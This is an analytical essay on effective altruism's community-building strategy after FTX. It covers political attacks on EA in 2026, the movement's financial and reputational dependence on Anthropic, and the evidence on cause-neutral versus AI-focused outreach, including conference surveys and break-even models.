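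The two trends reinforced each other. An AI safety organisation can recruit an accountant by saying that AI might be dangerous and the pay is decent, without first persuading them to care about distant strangers, then animals, then future people. EA's group houses, veganism and unusual relationships fitted badly with that pitch. A community that encourages people to reason from first principles will also always produce some subgroups that embarrass the rest. So people had good reasons to try building a professional AI safety field alongside the EA community, and Reardon thought the experiment worthwhile.

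After FTX collapsed, the experiment with AI-focused community building became "the only lifeboat in a storm", and people who might have tried both approaches abandoned the principles-first one together. Reardon thinks this made EA smaller and less able to recover, and left too few people asking what a good future would look like and whether AI safety workers were doing the right things. Reardon blames EA's decline mostly on members who accepted the story of catastrophe and were too ashamed to answer their critics.

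Reardon's explanation is hard to test because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy, and public interest in AI rose very quickly. People would probably have moved towards AI safety even if Bankman-Fried had been honest. Open Philanthropy's main reasons for spending more on AI, for instance, had little to do with EA's reputation. Reardon's account is more convincing about why people started calling themselves "EA-adjacent", which progress in AI doesn't explain.

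Reardon is also too hard on the people who felt ashamed. FTX's customers had lost billions of dollars, and EA organisations had accepted its founder's money and praised him. A confident public defence of EA in December 2022 would have looked callous. The same defence is much easier to make four years later, after a trial, a conviction and some changes at the organisations involved.

Reardon predicts that EA will soon be proud and ambitious again. A reader asked whether EA had depended on a social setting that no longer exists, pointing out that nobody can rerun a community's history. If that setting has gone, loyalty to the name may achieve little, and people should take the principles somewhere new. Reardon's optimism rests partly on Anthropic, whose founders have promised to give away most of their wealth. But Anthropic is also the best-known example of a company that keeps its distance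 from EA.

### The attacks of 2026

The Trump administration's attacks on EA in September 2026 were a difficult test of the case for distance. After prominent figures called for slower AI development, the US Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, placed EA-linked organisations in a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted tougher regulation. According to Nolan and Forlini, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said EA tried to force the military into submission with sanctimonious rhetoric. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes a wider effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

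A political adviser to Trump also wrote a memo that circulated in the White House, and Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy for *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. The adviser accused EA of putting foreigners before citizens, shrimp before families and possible machine minds before Americans. The memo names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, his sister Daniela, among the people who built the EA network. It still mentions Bankman-Fried nearly four years after FTX collapsed, though it doesn't connect him to the rest of the argument.

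Anthropic had spent years distancing itself from EA. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Dario Amodei has insisted in interviews that he isn't a member. But *Time* had found deep EA ties among the company's early staff and funders. Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, a leading EA proponent who works at Anthropic and used to run Open Philanthropy. In the model above, Anthropic had dropped the name while *c* stayed close to 100%.

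The case shows that denying a connection with EA doesn't stop a determined opponent from using it. Evasive answers may make matters worse, since the memo could present family and professional ties as a hidden "knot". But we can't know what would have happened if Anthropic had embraced the label. Officials might have attacked the company sooner, or had less to expose.

Trump's allies concentrated on Amodei, although Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had also called for slowing AI development. Someone who favours distance from EA could argue that the others were safer because they had fewer ties to it. But Amodei had already fallen out badly with the administration that year, and people close to Trump disliked his politics and thought him "a little too weird". These explanations are hard to separate, and Anthropic might have been the main target even without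 any ties to EA.

It is unclear whether the attacks harmed AI safety itself. EA gave the administration an unpopular-sounding group to blame, and Nolan and Forlini report fears that this could break up the emerging political agreement on AI rules. But the public doesn't seem to have become less worried. The *Politico* poll in which most Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity came after the campaign began, and Curi and Caputo describe AI safety as a bipartisan concern. This evidence doesn't show what legislators will do, or whether worry would have grown faster without the attacks.

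The administration's main objection was to slowing AI down. It already called people who wanted that "doomers", and it could have applied the word to an AI safety group with no connection to EA. Dropping the name therefore protects a group only against criticism of EA itself, such as complaints about shrimp welfare or Bankman-Fried. A new student group with its own funding and no history in the movement could probably avoid most of that criticism, but it would probably still reach an established organisation whose directors have spoken at EA conferences for ten years.

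EA's critics also disagree about what is wrong with it. Trump's allies see it as an enemy of the AI industry. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that it has grown too close to AI companies, and wants humanists to take the lead. On the left, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) says in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. CEA can't please all of them with one message. Stressing how many AI safety researchers work at Anthropic confirms Williams's complaint, while stressing how many want to slow Anthropic down confirms that of Trump's allies.

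Singer defended the name openly, pointing to the lives that effective charities had saved and to early warnings from people in EA that AI might not do what we want. Events have supported those warnings, and an open defence lets EA take credit for them, which an AI safety organisation that has denied any connection with EA can't easily do.

### Relying on Anthropic

Anthropic's share listing in November 2026 made its connection with EA more valuable and more dangerous. A few months earlier, Dina (2026) had suggested in *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* that AI shares, particularly Anthropic's, could create the largest concentration of EA-aligned wealth since FTX.

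The possible sums are much larger than anything Bankman-Fried gave. In *'Voluntary, revocable'*, Canelakes (2026) reports a TechCrunch estimate that Anthropic's charitable commitments were worth about $156 billion at $95 a share. About $80 billion of this was in a fund the company controls. Employees had pledged around $23 billion in shares, and Anthropic would add roughly $53 billion in matching shares. About half the staff take part in the scheme. Anthropic matches pledges from longer-serving employees three to one and those from newer staff one to one.

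Anthropic's seven founders have separately promised to give away 80% of their shares, which would have been worth $112 billion at the listing price. In its filing, the company calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. They have no legal force, and the founders haven't decided when to give or to whom.

Much of this money may never reach EA causes. Anthropic has already promised $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco area, and *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that at least one founder will donate to a US government savings programme for children. The figures for how much people connected with Anthropic might give away don't show how much an EA group or a malaria charity will receive. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and those who put them in donor-advised funds,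 which hold money for later gifts to charity, face no annual deadline for paying it out.

Anthropic differs from FTX in important ways. It sells a product that many people use, and the charitable money is in its own shares, whereas Bankman-Fried took his customers' deposits. Thousands of employees can also make their own decisions about giving, so one person's crime or change of heart wouldn't end all of it. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, a nonprofit that funds research on wild animals, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. He expected mid-sized donors to play an outsized role.

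But donors who own the same shares are not fully independent of each other. Each $1 change in Anthropic's share price changes TechCrunch's total by about $1.6 billion. The price rose above $111 on the first day of trading and closed at $87.64 two sessions later, when the same commitments were worth about $144 billion. Suppose a charity gets 60% of its budget from 40 Anthropic employees. Having 40 donors rather than one protects the charity if a donor loses interest. But if the shares halve in value and the employees' gifts fall in proportion, the charity loses 30% of its budget, just as it would if one employee had given the whole 60%.

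Before the listing, Reardon noticed that people were worried about an AI bubble in 2026 much as they had worried about a cryptocurrency bubble in 2022, when nobody suspected fraud. Charities can reduce the financial risk by selling donated shares when they arrive and by not committing money that donors have only promised. The Future Fund's grantees learned in 2022 how risky it is to rely on promised money.

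Coefficient Giving's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Pollard reports that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it personally. They haven't said which nonprofit, so outsiders can't tell how much Coefficient Giving's future grants depend on Anthropic's share price. If they depend on it heavily, CEA could recruit hundreds of Anthropic employees as donors and still have most of its funding depend on one company.

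The reputational risk would remain even if every charity sold its shares at once. If an Anthropic model caused a disaster, journalists would bring up the company's EA ties. Its executives' denials did not protect Anthropic from the White House, and they would not protect EA either. Some people in EA also want governments to stop or slow the development of advanced AI, which could sharply reduce the value of Anthropic's shares. An AI safety group that hopes for a large gift from Anthropic's staff therefore has a conflict of interest and a reason to be quieter about such policies, whether or not "effective altruism" appears in its name. It could publish the share of its income that comes from people at AI companies so that readers can take this into account when judging its recommendations.

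## Is principles-first community building neutral between causes in practice?

CEA promotes general principles, but its programmes give much more attention to some causes than to others. Zach Robinson published figures for the content on the three main stages at the 2023 EA Global conferences. Cross-cause subjects, such as skills, cause prioritisation and growing the movement, made up 33% of it. His percentages for individual causes are shares of the remaining 67%, so multiplying each by 0.67 gives its share of all the content.

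| Subject | Share of cause-specific content | Share of all main-stage content |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-cause | – | 33% |
| Existential risk | 64% | 43% |
| Global health and development | 21% | 14% |
| Animal welfare | 15% | 10% |

Existential risk got 43% of the programme, about three times as much as global health and more than four times as much as animal welfare. Some of that share may have covered engineered pandemics or nuclear war, so the figures don't show how much was about AI. They also leave out meetups, workshops and speed meetings, which would raise the cross-cause share.

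The introductory course divides its time more evenly, with three weeks on global health and animal welfare before three on AI and the long-run future, but it uses the causes differently. Global health supplies examples of how much charities differ in impact, and animal welfare readings teach "radical empathy". The middle weeks then present the case that this century may matter more than any other. A student could easily conclude that the weeks on health and animals are preparation for the weeks on AI. The reason for this order may just be that concrete examples are easier to start with. An organiser could test whether the order affects students by reversing it for half the groups and asking everyone at the end what they want to work on.

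It's hard to tell whether the balance has changed since 2023. In 2024 Robinson expected AI safety to keep getting the most attention, though he sometimes worried that this could go too far. *A reflection on EA Global London*, CEA's review of its 2025 conference, reports attendance and cost but doesn't break down the sessions by cause. It mentions a panel on insect farming and a packed closing session on EA's relationship to AI safety, but we can't infer the proportions from these two examples. The EA Global page for that year's New York conference advertised "the full range of causes". The growth figures in *CEA is growing again* sort people by how involved they are, not by the cause they favour. CEA could update the 2023 figures with little effort by classifying the talks in its conference programmes.

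The tilt doesn't extend to everything CEA does. One staff member recalls in *10 Years of EA Global* that the events team wanted more animal welfare content in 2022 and settled on a panel about aquatic animals. EA Funds, which is now part of CEA, has recently been most active in animal welfare. According to *Building sustainable momentum*, its Animal Welfare Fund raised $9.9 million in 2025, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. The other three funds, including the one that supports AI safety, were in maintenance mode until CEA could hire full-time chairs for them.

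### Where does the tilt come from?

Robinson says CEA's choice between causes is influenced by its staff, its funders, and people who have thought a lot about the question. In an informal 2023 survey, CEA's staff named about five key priorities each on average. They chose reducing existential risk most often, followed by preventing existential catastrophe from AI.

The funder influences CEA partly through obligation, since most of CEA's money came from Open Philanthropy's catastrophic-risk team. Robinson wanted to run more events on animal welfare and global health but expected obstacles: funders differ in how much they will pay for community building, CEA's team had limited time, and some staff weren't interested. The funder's priorities were one reason CEA devoted its 2024 Bay Area conference to catastrophic risks.

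Funders can have good reasons to spend more on community building in one field than in another. If AI safety is short of people and malaria prevention is short of money, a conference that recruits people will help AI safety more, even if the two causes are equally important. One reader of Robinson's post accepted this but worried that members would mistake the funding for a judgement about importance. The reader pointed out that the importance of existential risk didn't change when Bankman-Fried started giving money away or when his fraud came to light.

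The same reader noticed that the three influences aren't independent. What CEA can get funding for affects who wants to work there, and the staff's views affect which experts they defer to. This matters because Robinson takes some comfort in these groups largely agreeing. Suppose three advisers each have a 70% chance of being right about which of two causes is better, and neither cause is favoured at the outset. If all three reach the same answer independently, it has about a 93% chance of being right, but if two of them simply follow the third, the chance is still 70%. CEA's case is presumably somewhere in between.

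The reader wanted CEA to protect newcomers by explaining early which of its choices between causes are practical or tactical. Funders who want to pay for recruitment into existential risk work should call it that, not "general EA". This would take almost no effort and would also address the 2023 working group's concern that outreach understated the motives behind it.

### The survey loop

CEA's deference to experts has its own problem. Robinson described a cycle in which surveys from the Meta Coordination Forum influence who gets invited to the next one. EA Forum's *Leaders Forum* dates the event to 2016, when it was called the Leaders Forum.

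Suppose the meeting has 40 places, and 22 attendees think existential risk should come first. A survey of them finds that 55% of leaders favour existential risk. The organisers take this as a reason to focus on it, so next year they give five more of the 40 places to people who work on it. The figure rises to 68%, and to 80% after another round. Nobody has changed their mind, but anyone reading the three surveys in order would think leaders were being won over.

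These numbers are invented, and Robinson raises the cycle as a worry but has not shown that it happens. He feels torn about deference. CEA has little in-house expertise in comparing causes, so relying on well-informed people can be a form of humility. Testing whether the cycle is real would require each year's invitation list and the reasons for the choices. The published surveys are a poor substitute. In the discussion of *EA Leaders Forum*, Aaron Gertler's write-up of the 2019 survey, a reader asked about organisations that seemed to be missing. Some of them did have people at the event who hadn't answered the survey or were listed under another employer.

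It is also hard to get the views of people who don't attend coordination meetings. *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 post event summary* reports 39 attendees that year. Moss and Sleegers (2025), in *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*, received answers from 25 attendees. They also sent a shorter version to other organisations associated with EA but got only seven replies, so they focused on the forum. Their survey was about funding and skills, but a survey about causes could easily get as few replies from outside the forum.

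CEA could instead follow the views of the whole community, but Robinson rejects simply mirroring them because some members have thought about causes much more than others and many will change their minds. A reader asked whether CEA could give more weight to people who had thought harder. Robinson agreed that weighted views should count as one piece of evidence among many, but he thought weighting could create a version of the same cycle. If EA organisations run more events and fund more jobs for one cause, people who favour that cause will find it easier to become highly engaged, and their views will then get more weight.

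The reader replied that this was still probably the least selected group available, since CEA's staff, donors and chosen experts have been selected even more narrowly. That seems fair. A weighted survey of the whole community would have some of the bias Robinson fears, but probably less than a survey of 40 invited leaders.

### Judging organisers by their members' careers

In *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA*, Harri Besceli points to a source of bias much closer to students. Under the CEA grants that Besceli ran from 2018 to 2021, organisers' funding depended largely on which jobs their members took, so someone at CEA had to judge which jobs counted. Besceli would be very wary of a university careers counsellor whose own job depended on students entering particular professions.

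Peter Singer compared reasoning to an escalator because people who step on can't know in advance where it will take them. Besceli thinks EA's community builders often have a good idea of where people will end up, because they designed the recruitment process to take them there. In these cases, the group asks students how they can do the most good but has already settled on the answers it hopes to hear. Besceli thinks it's more honest to recruit for AI safety directly if that is the real aim. This criticism of principles-first work in practice is therefore also an argument for the AI-focused approach.

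Besceli doesn't know how common this way of judging groups still is, but CEA counts careers. In *CEA is growing again*, the fifth tier of the funnel consists of people who took part in CEA's programmes in the previous three years and now hold a "high-impact" job, according to public LinkedIn data. This tier grew from about 2,250 people in 2024 to about 2,700 in 2025. CEA doesn't claim to have caused all these career changes, and it acknowledges that the measure misses donations and jobs whose impact is harder to recognise. It plans that from 2027 its main growth goal will be to increase the number of people making contributions on this scale.

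Any count of job placements depends on which jobs are considered good. A reader of Besceli's post feared that EA would become mainly a recruiting pipeline for Anthropic, and saw this as another reason not to judge student groups by job placements. Some members think a safety job at Anthropic is among the best a person can take, while others think the company is making a catastrophe more likely. CEA takes a side whether or not it counts such a job. This does less harm when CEA uses the count to describe itself as a whole than when it uses the count to decide which organisers to pay. Counting donations as well would help by crediting people who stay in ordinary jobs and fund malaria nets. CEA's new head of evaluation told readers of *CEA is growing again* that working out its impact on both careers and donations was a top priority.

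Reardon, who is starting a project to revive in-person EA groups, wants to drop placement targets. Many programmes count how many participants go on to a few well-known organisations, which Reardon thinks discourages people from working out their own view of the world. Reardon would instead ask whether members push back impressively and teach visitors something important. This removes the list of approved jobs but relies heavily on one person's taste, and an organiser can be most impressed by people who reason as they do. Reardon would still count the project as a failure if very few people went on to ambitious, impactful work.

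### Honest convergence or selection?

People who reason well about the same evidence should often agree, so a community full of AI safety workers might have got the answer right. Besceli accepts that any community with shared principles will converge to some extent, but complains that social pressures and incentives increasingly explain the agreement in EA better than open inquiry does.

Selection can produce agreement even when no one promotes particular conclusions. Besceli describes people who are committed to EA's principles but don't share its usual conclusions, or its taste for quantitative methods and economic thinking. Others see them as less "aligned" and as weaker candidates for jobs. They feel less at home, so they drift away. Growth targets can make this worse, because it's easier to engage people who already agree.

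Suppose 100 people join a group, and 40 of them favour AI safety. A few years later, 80% of the members do. Perhaps 40 of the other 60 heard good arguments and changed their minds, leaving 80 out of 100. Or perhaps nobody changed their mind and 50 of the 60 left, leaving 40 out of 50. A survey of current members would give the same percentage in both cases. To tell them apart, the organiser would have to record everyone's views when they joined and later contact all 100, including those who left.

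One forum user recalled an estimate from about 2017 that around 2% of early members were dropping out each year. At that rate, about 18 of the 100 would leave over ten years. Even if all 18 favoured other causes, AI's share would rise only from 40% to 49%, so departures among committed members probably can't explain a large shift. Selection could be much stronger among newcomers without being measured, because a student who stops coming after the second week may never be counted.

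Following the leavers wouldn't settle everything, because people can also change their minds for bad reasons, such as wanting a job. Researchers could also compare groups whose organisers gain from particular career choices with groups whose organisers don't. If students in both moved towards AI at the same rate, Besceli's incentives would look less important. Another test is whether well-informed outsiders with nothing to gain reach the same conclusions.

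Readers of Besceli's post disagreed about how well EA does on that last test. One thought the usual arguments for longtermism and AI catastrophe were nowhere near the standard of economics, and pointed out that economists vigorously dispute them. The Swiss community builder who had defended teaching EA's conclusions replied that it depended on the conclusion. Few experts dispute that nuclear war and pandemics are serious risks, and many people outside EA worry about AI's effects on bioterrorism and democracy. The belief that AI will cause a catastrophe by default is much more contested, even within EA. This suggests that an organiser should present some claims more confidently than others. But a student can't use that to rank AI against malaria, and agreement that a risk is serious isn't enough to justify giving it 43% of a conference programme.

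### Team or customers?

How much CEA should care about members' preferences depends partly on whom it works for. Robinson wrote that he saw the community as CEA's team and not its customers, because CEA's main goal is to improve the world. Global health donors who want more global health talks would have a strong claim to them as customers, but if they are teammates, CEA can refuse when it thinks other talks would do more good.

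One critic replied that four of CEA's five programmes work by serving members, often with things that are free or hard to get elsewhere, so members are customers in the way that parishioners are customers of their church. The critic thought CEA should change its name if it wouldn't serve them. A former CEA employee answered that CEA is the Centre for Effective *Altruism*, not for Effective Altruists.

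Someone who had helped found EA Global argued that CEA's power comes from the community. People let it run the central conference and forum because they see it as their representative, and they expect it to act for them in return. On this view, members have invested far more in CEA than its donors have. Members are giving much of their working lives, while a bare-bones leadership organisation would need only a few hundred thousand dollars a year, which they could raise themselves.

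Another reader thought CEA's duties should vary by programme. Anyone who dislikes EA Global can organise another conference, so CEA should be fairly free to choose the talks, as long as it cooperates with people who hold their own events nearby. There is usually room for only one EA group at a university and one main forum for the movement, so CEA owes members more say over those. The EA Global founder objected that CEA had taken over an earlier EA conference because both sides wanted a single central one. The reader agreed that this history could strengthen CEA's obligations.

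The distinction between programmes is useful even if EA Global has been misclassified. CEA should be strict about treating causes fairly in programmes to which members have no realistic alternative, but it can favour a cause in other programmes if it says so. An employee on CEA's forum team gave a good reason not to let members decide everything. Existing users mostly disliked the forum's 2023 redesign, but new users overwhelmingly liked it, so a vote would have left out the people the redesign was meant to attract. Robinson eventually suggested dropping the analogy because it was causing confusion about whether CEA would listen.

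### What do people outside AI get?

In 2026, a commenter who doesn't work on AI complained on Reardon's post that taking part in EA had become less worthwhile. The commenter said that people outside AI increasingly spent their time at EA Global describing their work to others who could rarely help and sometimes looked down on it. The commenter also missed the Forethought Foundation, which had funded dozens of doctoral students from various fields to study global priorities. Its successor works on the transition to superintelligent AI and relies mostly on its own staff. The commenter thought funding for projects outside AI had "dried up".

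Another reader answered with figures. Coefficient Giving had added $175 million to the $100 million it was already giving GiveWell for 2026. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, had moved $140 million in 2024, up from $25 million in 2022. Probably Good's job board had listed 148 jobs in four days, only ten of them in its AI safety category.

The commenter conceded the point about total funding but said that individuals still had far fewer fellowships and small grants to apply for than five years earlier. The other reader doubted this too, and listed several current programmes for people outside AI. Neither had counted the opportunities in both periods, so the question remains open. The funding also doesn't resolve the complaint about conferences, because an extra $175 million for GiveWell would not necessarily help global health researchers meet useful people at EA Global.

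The conferences seem to work well for people in AI. MIT FutureTech (2026), a research group that studies AI and the economy, described a productive trip to EA Global in London that May. The group met researchers and leaders from Epoch and the UK's AI safety institute, among others, and found a lot of excitement about its work among people in AI economics and safety.

But the commenter wasn't asking for equal time. They pointed out that someone in global health who can attend two conferences a year may learn more at two global health conferences. Reardon replied that this had always been true for specialists, and that EA was mainly for choosing a field and staying motivated. If so, established specialists have lost less than they think. Newcomers may lose more, because a student can't compare global health with AI very well if experienced global health people have stopped coming.

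The community may also favour some approaches to AI over others. An organiser at PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, told Robinson that the community now seemed interested only in technical AI safety. Open Philanthropy had declined to fund PauseAI, and the organiser thought EA preferred research and elite circles to public campaigning. A conference could therefore devote half its programme to AI and still neglect some of the main approaches to it.

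CEA's satisfaction scores can't settle the complaint. The 2025 London conference scored 9.07 out of 10 on whether attendees would recommend it to a friend with similar interests, the highest of any EA Global so far. But only 523 of the 1,596 attendees answered, and the survey left out people who had already stopped attending. CEA could publish the scores by cause and ask past attendees from global health and animal welfare why they no longer come.

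## Which approach brings in more people who do useful work?

The choice between an AI course and a principles course depends partly on what students do afterwards. A small model with invented numbers shows which facts would settle it.

### A break-even model

In a hypothetical example, an AI course and a principles course cost the same to run. The AI course sends six students into AI safety and one into other valuable work, such as malaria prevention. The principles course sends four into AI safety and eight into other valuable work. These figures leave out anyone who would have taken the same job without the course. Students from the AI course start contributing after three years and students from the principles course after four, as in the earlier table of preparation times.

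Let *T* be the number of years until AGI, and count only the work people do before then. Let *w* be the value of a year of other work, as a fraction of the value of a year of AI safety work. The two courses are then worth:

- AI course: (*T* − 3) × (6 + *w*)
- Principles course: (*T* − 4) × (4 + 8*w*)

If AGI is ten years away and other work is half as valuable as AI safety work (*w* = 0.5), the principles course is slightly better, at 6 × 8 = 48 against 7 × 6.5 = 45.5 for the AI course. The two are equal when *w* is about 0.44, so the principles course is better for an organiser who values other work more than that. A shorter timeline raises the break-even point.

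| Years until AGI | Break-even value of *w* |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.44 |
| 7 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 1.33 |

With five years left, the principles course breaks even only if a year of malaria work is worth a third more than a year of AI safety work. With four years or fewer, nobody from the course is ready in time.

What students would have done anyway can matter as much as the timeline. Suppose two of the AI course's six recruits would have gone into AI safety without it. The course then adds only four, and with ten years to go the break-even point drops from 0.44 to about 0.10. An organiser who thinks other work is a fifth as valuable as AI safety work should switch to the principles course. If some of the principles course's recruits would also have found their jobs without it, the break-even point would rise.

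Researchers can measure how many people each approach brings in, how long those people take to become useful, and, with more effort, what they would have done otherwise. Surveys can't determine *w*, which depends on people's values and how the causes compare.

### The 2024 Bay Area conference

CEA came closest to trying the AI-focused approach in February 2024, when it devoted its Bay Area conference to global catastrophic risks, mainly advanced AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. All the sessions dealt with these risks or with work to reduce them, such as policy and community building. CEA's events team kept the EA Global name and the usual admissions process. People who worked on other causes had the same chance of getting in, but the team warned them they would probably find the event less useful.

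The Bay Area conferences already attracted mostly people interested in these risks, especially AI. Some attendees from other causes had found past events less valuable because few of their colleagues came. The team therefore saw the theme partly as a way to tell people what to expect.

This tested a new theme but kept the same name and recruitment channels, so someone who avoids anything called "EA" would still have stayed away. The team doubted that a separately branded conference on catastrophic risks would attract many new people, because the field barely existed outside EA. The team was more hopeful about a conference on AI safety alone, but its members weren't AI experts and would have needed a partner.

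According to EA Global (2024), 820 people attended. The table compares their answers with those from the year before. A "connection" here is someone the attendee would feel comfortable asking for a favour.

| Average per respondent | Bay Area 2024 (themed) | Bay Area 2023 | All three 2023 conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of recommending it (0–10) | 8.78 | 8.54 | 8.70 |
| New connections | 9.05 | 11.5 | 9.72 |
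| Connections likely to help their work | 4.15 | 4.8 | 4.09 |
| Meetings booked in the conference app | 6.73 | 5.26 | 5.24 |

Attendees booked more meetings than in 2023 but made fewer new connections, and they rated the event about as highly. Only 184 people, or 22%, filled in the survey, so small differences in the ratings may just reflect who answered.

The team also asked attendees to compare the event with a standard EA Global. 37% found it more valuable, 34% about as valuable and 9% less valuable, while the remaining 20% had never been to an EA Global. Among those who could compare, about 46% preferred the themed event and 11% the standard one. But people who expected to get nothing from the theme probably didn't attend. Some attendees thought the event focused too much on AI at the expense of other risks, and some missed talking to people from other causes.

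About 90% of respondents thought they would more likely than not have come without the theme, and about half put the chance at 90% or higher. Taken at face value, these answers imply that 9% to 35% of the audience, or roughly 75 to 290 people, came because of the theme. A couple of first-time attendees with more than 15 years of work experience said they came because of the theme. The team couldn't tell whether it had lost as many experienced people who work on other causes.

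CEA went back to an ordinary conference in 2025. A staff member, answering a question under CEA's *Announcing EA Global 2025* (2024), said this was because CEA now aimed for principles-first community building and because a large majority of the 2024 attendees would have come anyway. CEA's *EAG Bay Area* (2025) gave the same two reasons.

The attendance figures are a weak reason to drop the theme. If most people would come either way, CEA should run whichever event is more useful to them, and attendees who could compare the two tended to favour the themed one. The better argument for dropping it is strategic: a general conference also serves people from other causes, whom the 2024 survey mostly missed, and CEA had decided that serving them was part of its job.

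Zach and Oscar reported that the 2025 event was the largest EA Global in the United States since 2022. Applications to EA Global had fallen in each of the previous two years, and CEA was working to reverse that. It told people that extra places cost little and that it had accepted about 84% of applicants in the most recent year. Given these efforts, it would be a mistake to credit the event's size to dropping the theme.

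One reader of the 2024 review suggested holding an AI safety event without the EA name, which might attract far more people. CEA had looked into this but wasn't sure it should run the event itself. Others have since held such events. Swiss AI Safety Days (2026) reports that its first conference, held in Zurich in 2025, drew more than 200 participants and 20 organisations. Participants rated it 4.6 out of 5, and 80% left with "concrete next steps", which could mean a job application or just an email. To compare the event with EA Global, we would also need to know how many participants already belonged to EA and what all of them were doing a year later.

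Another reader objected that people can't judge a conference's effect on their work while they are still there. The team agreed, and said it usually sends another survey about three months later. It also pointed to Open Philanthropy's survey of longtermists and the EA Survey, in which people report what influenced their careers, often years after an event. These later answers are more useful than ratings given at the conference, though people may still misjudge how their careers would have gone without it.

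### CEA's growth in 2025

CEA's 2025 results are the best recent evidence that principles-first outreach can still attract people. CEA aimed for growth of 7.5–10% and achieved 20–25% at each tier of its funnel. The percentages in this table are calculated from the counts in *CEA is growing again*. For the regional conferences and pilot universities, they are lower than the percentages CEA printed beside the same counts.

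| People counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website visitors who viewed at least three pages | 31,000 | 40,208 | +30% |
| EA Forum users who logged in | 11,318 | 11,419 | +1% |
| Graduates of online courses | 561 | 769 | +37% |
| Graduates of introductory courses at pilot universities | 113 | 235 | +108% |
| Attendees at regional conferences (EAGx) | 2,866 | 3,238 | +13% |
| Attendees at EA Global | 2,294 | 2,943 | +28% |

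Some of the growth was recovery after two years of moderate decline, and CEA had chosen to put off recruiting in the second of those years. CEA had also based its targets on what its programme leads thought they could readily achieve, so it may have beaten the targets because the leads were cautious. One reader asked for figures from earlier years, since a 25% rise is less impressive if engagement often moves by 10% or 20%. Zach and Oscar thought, from unfinished data, that EA was still larger in 2025 than in 2021, before FTX's money and fame enlarged it.

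CEA achieved this growth while its like-for-like spending rose by only 0.4%. The costs tied to the regional conferences, courses and EA Global hardly changed, though CEA spent at least 24% more on reaching newcomers, much of it to improve EA's image. For EA Global, two of the most effective steps were moving the East Coast conference to New York and sending more emails. These steps would probably increase attendance at an AI safety conference too, so the growth may reflect CEA's marketing more than the appeal of general principles.

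CEA's count of people in "high-impact" jobs is also weak evidence of its effect. The count rose by about a fifth, to roughly 2,700, but it includes anyone with such a job who clicked even one link in CEA's newsletter in the previous three years. A machine learning researcher who clicked on one article in 2023 and entered AI safety through a technical fellowship in 2025 would count. Around 30% of the increase came from people who already had high-impact jobs when they first engaged with CEA.

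Another reason not to credit the 2025 campaign with these jobs is that CEA estimates the number also grew by about 20% in 2024, when engagement with most of its programmes was falling. People take time to change careers, so CEA thinks the 2025 figure mostly reflects its work in 2023 and 2024. That figure is also partly an estimate, because CEA stopped receiving the necessary data in November and extended the trend from earlier months.

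To use the model, we need to know how many people changed what they did because of CEA, and how many of them work on AI safety rather than other causes. CEA hasn't yet estimated the first number, and its growth report doesn't give the second. If most of the 2,700 work on AI, principles-first outreach may be a good way to staff AI safety. If most work on other causes, the case for principles-first outreach depends much more on *w*.

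### Which messages do people like?

People in EA had argued for years, with almost no data, about how to describe their work. Rethink Priorities ran three pilot studies to test how the public reacts to different descriptions.

In the study most relevant to the organiser, about 1,200 British adults read the names and descriptions of several ideas and causes, then rated how much they liked each one. They liked AI safety, pandemic preparedness and global catastrophic risk reduction best. They rated effective altruism, effective giving and action on climate change slightly lower, and longtermism much lower. The researchers estimated that about 70% of people would pick effective giving over longtermism. When respondents chose what they would like to learn more about, they most often picked AI safety and global catastrophic risk reduction.

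These results weren't obvious beforehand. Users of Manifold, a prediction website, gave a 72% chance that the British respondents would like effective giving more than AI safety. The Manifold users were wrong on four of the six questions about the studies.

In another of the studies, about 2,100 Americans saw a name, a description, or both. "Effective altruism" did noticeably worse when people saw only the name, apparently because many didn't know what it meant and gave a neutral answer. "Effective giving" was popular even without a description. An organiser advertising an EA course should therefore put a sentence of explanation on the poster.

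The remaining study gave about 1,400 Americans milder or more controversial descriptions of each cause. The milder description of AI risk mentioned research and regulation to keep advanced AI safe, while the more controversial one mentioned possible human extinction. People generally liked the controversial descriptions less, but the difference varied greatly by cause and disappeared for pandemics and climate change. An organiser who talks openly about extinction may therefore lose some listeners.

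Rethink Priorities warned readers not to rely heavily on these pilots. The samples could detect only fairly large differences, and other descriptions might have produced different results. An earlier set of its tests seems to have been more favorable to longtermism. A commenter on *Long termism vs existential risk* interpreted those tests as showing that the educated public responded about equally well to longtermism and existential risk. The commenter noted that the most popular messages described unspecified threats and none was specifically about AI.

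The pilots count against the idea that the public finds AI safety too strange to hear about. They are much weaker evidence about recruitment, because the average person's opinion matters little to an organiser who needs a dozen committed students. Suppose 1,000 students see each of two posters for a course. Nearly everyone mildly likes the first, and ten sign up. Half dislike the second, but 30 find it fascinating and sign up. A survey like these would favour the first poster, even though the second recruited three times as many students.

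In a small pilot by Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety, participants spent an average of three minutes with educational material on catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, 79% reported more concern and 80% reported more support for federal regulation. Some may have answered this way because they felt they were supposed to be worried, and the effect could fade within a week. Even lasting concern would be more useful to a campaign for regulation than to an organiser looking for future researchers, since very few worried people change careers.

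### How do people enter AI safety?

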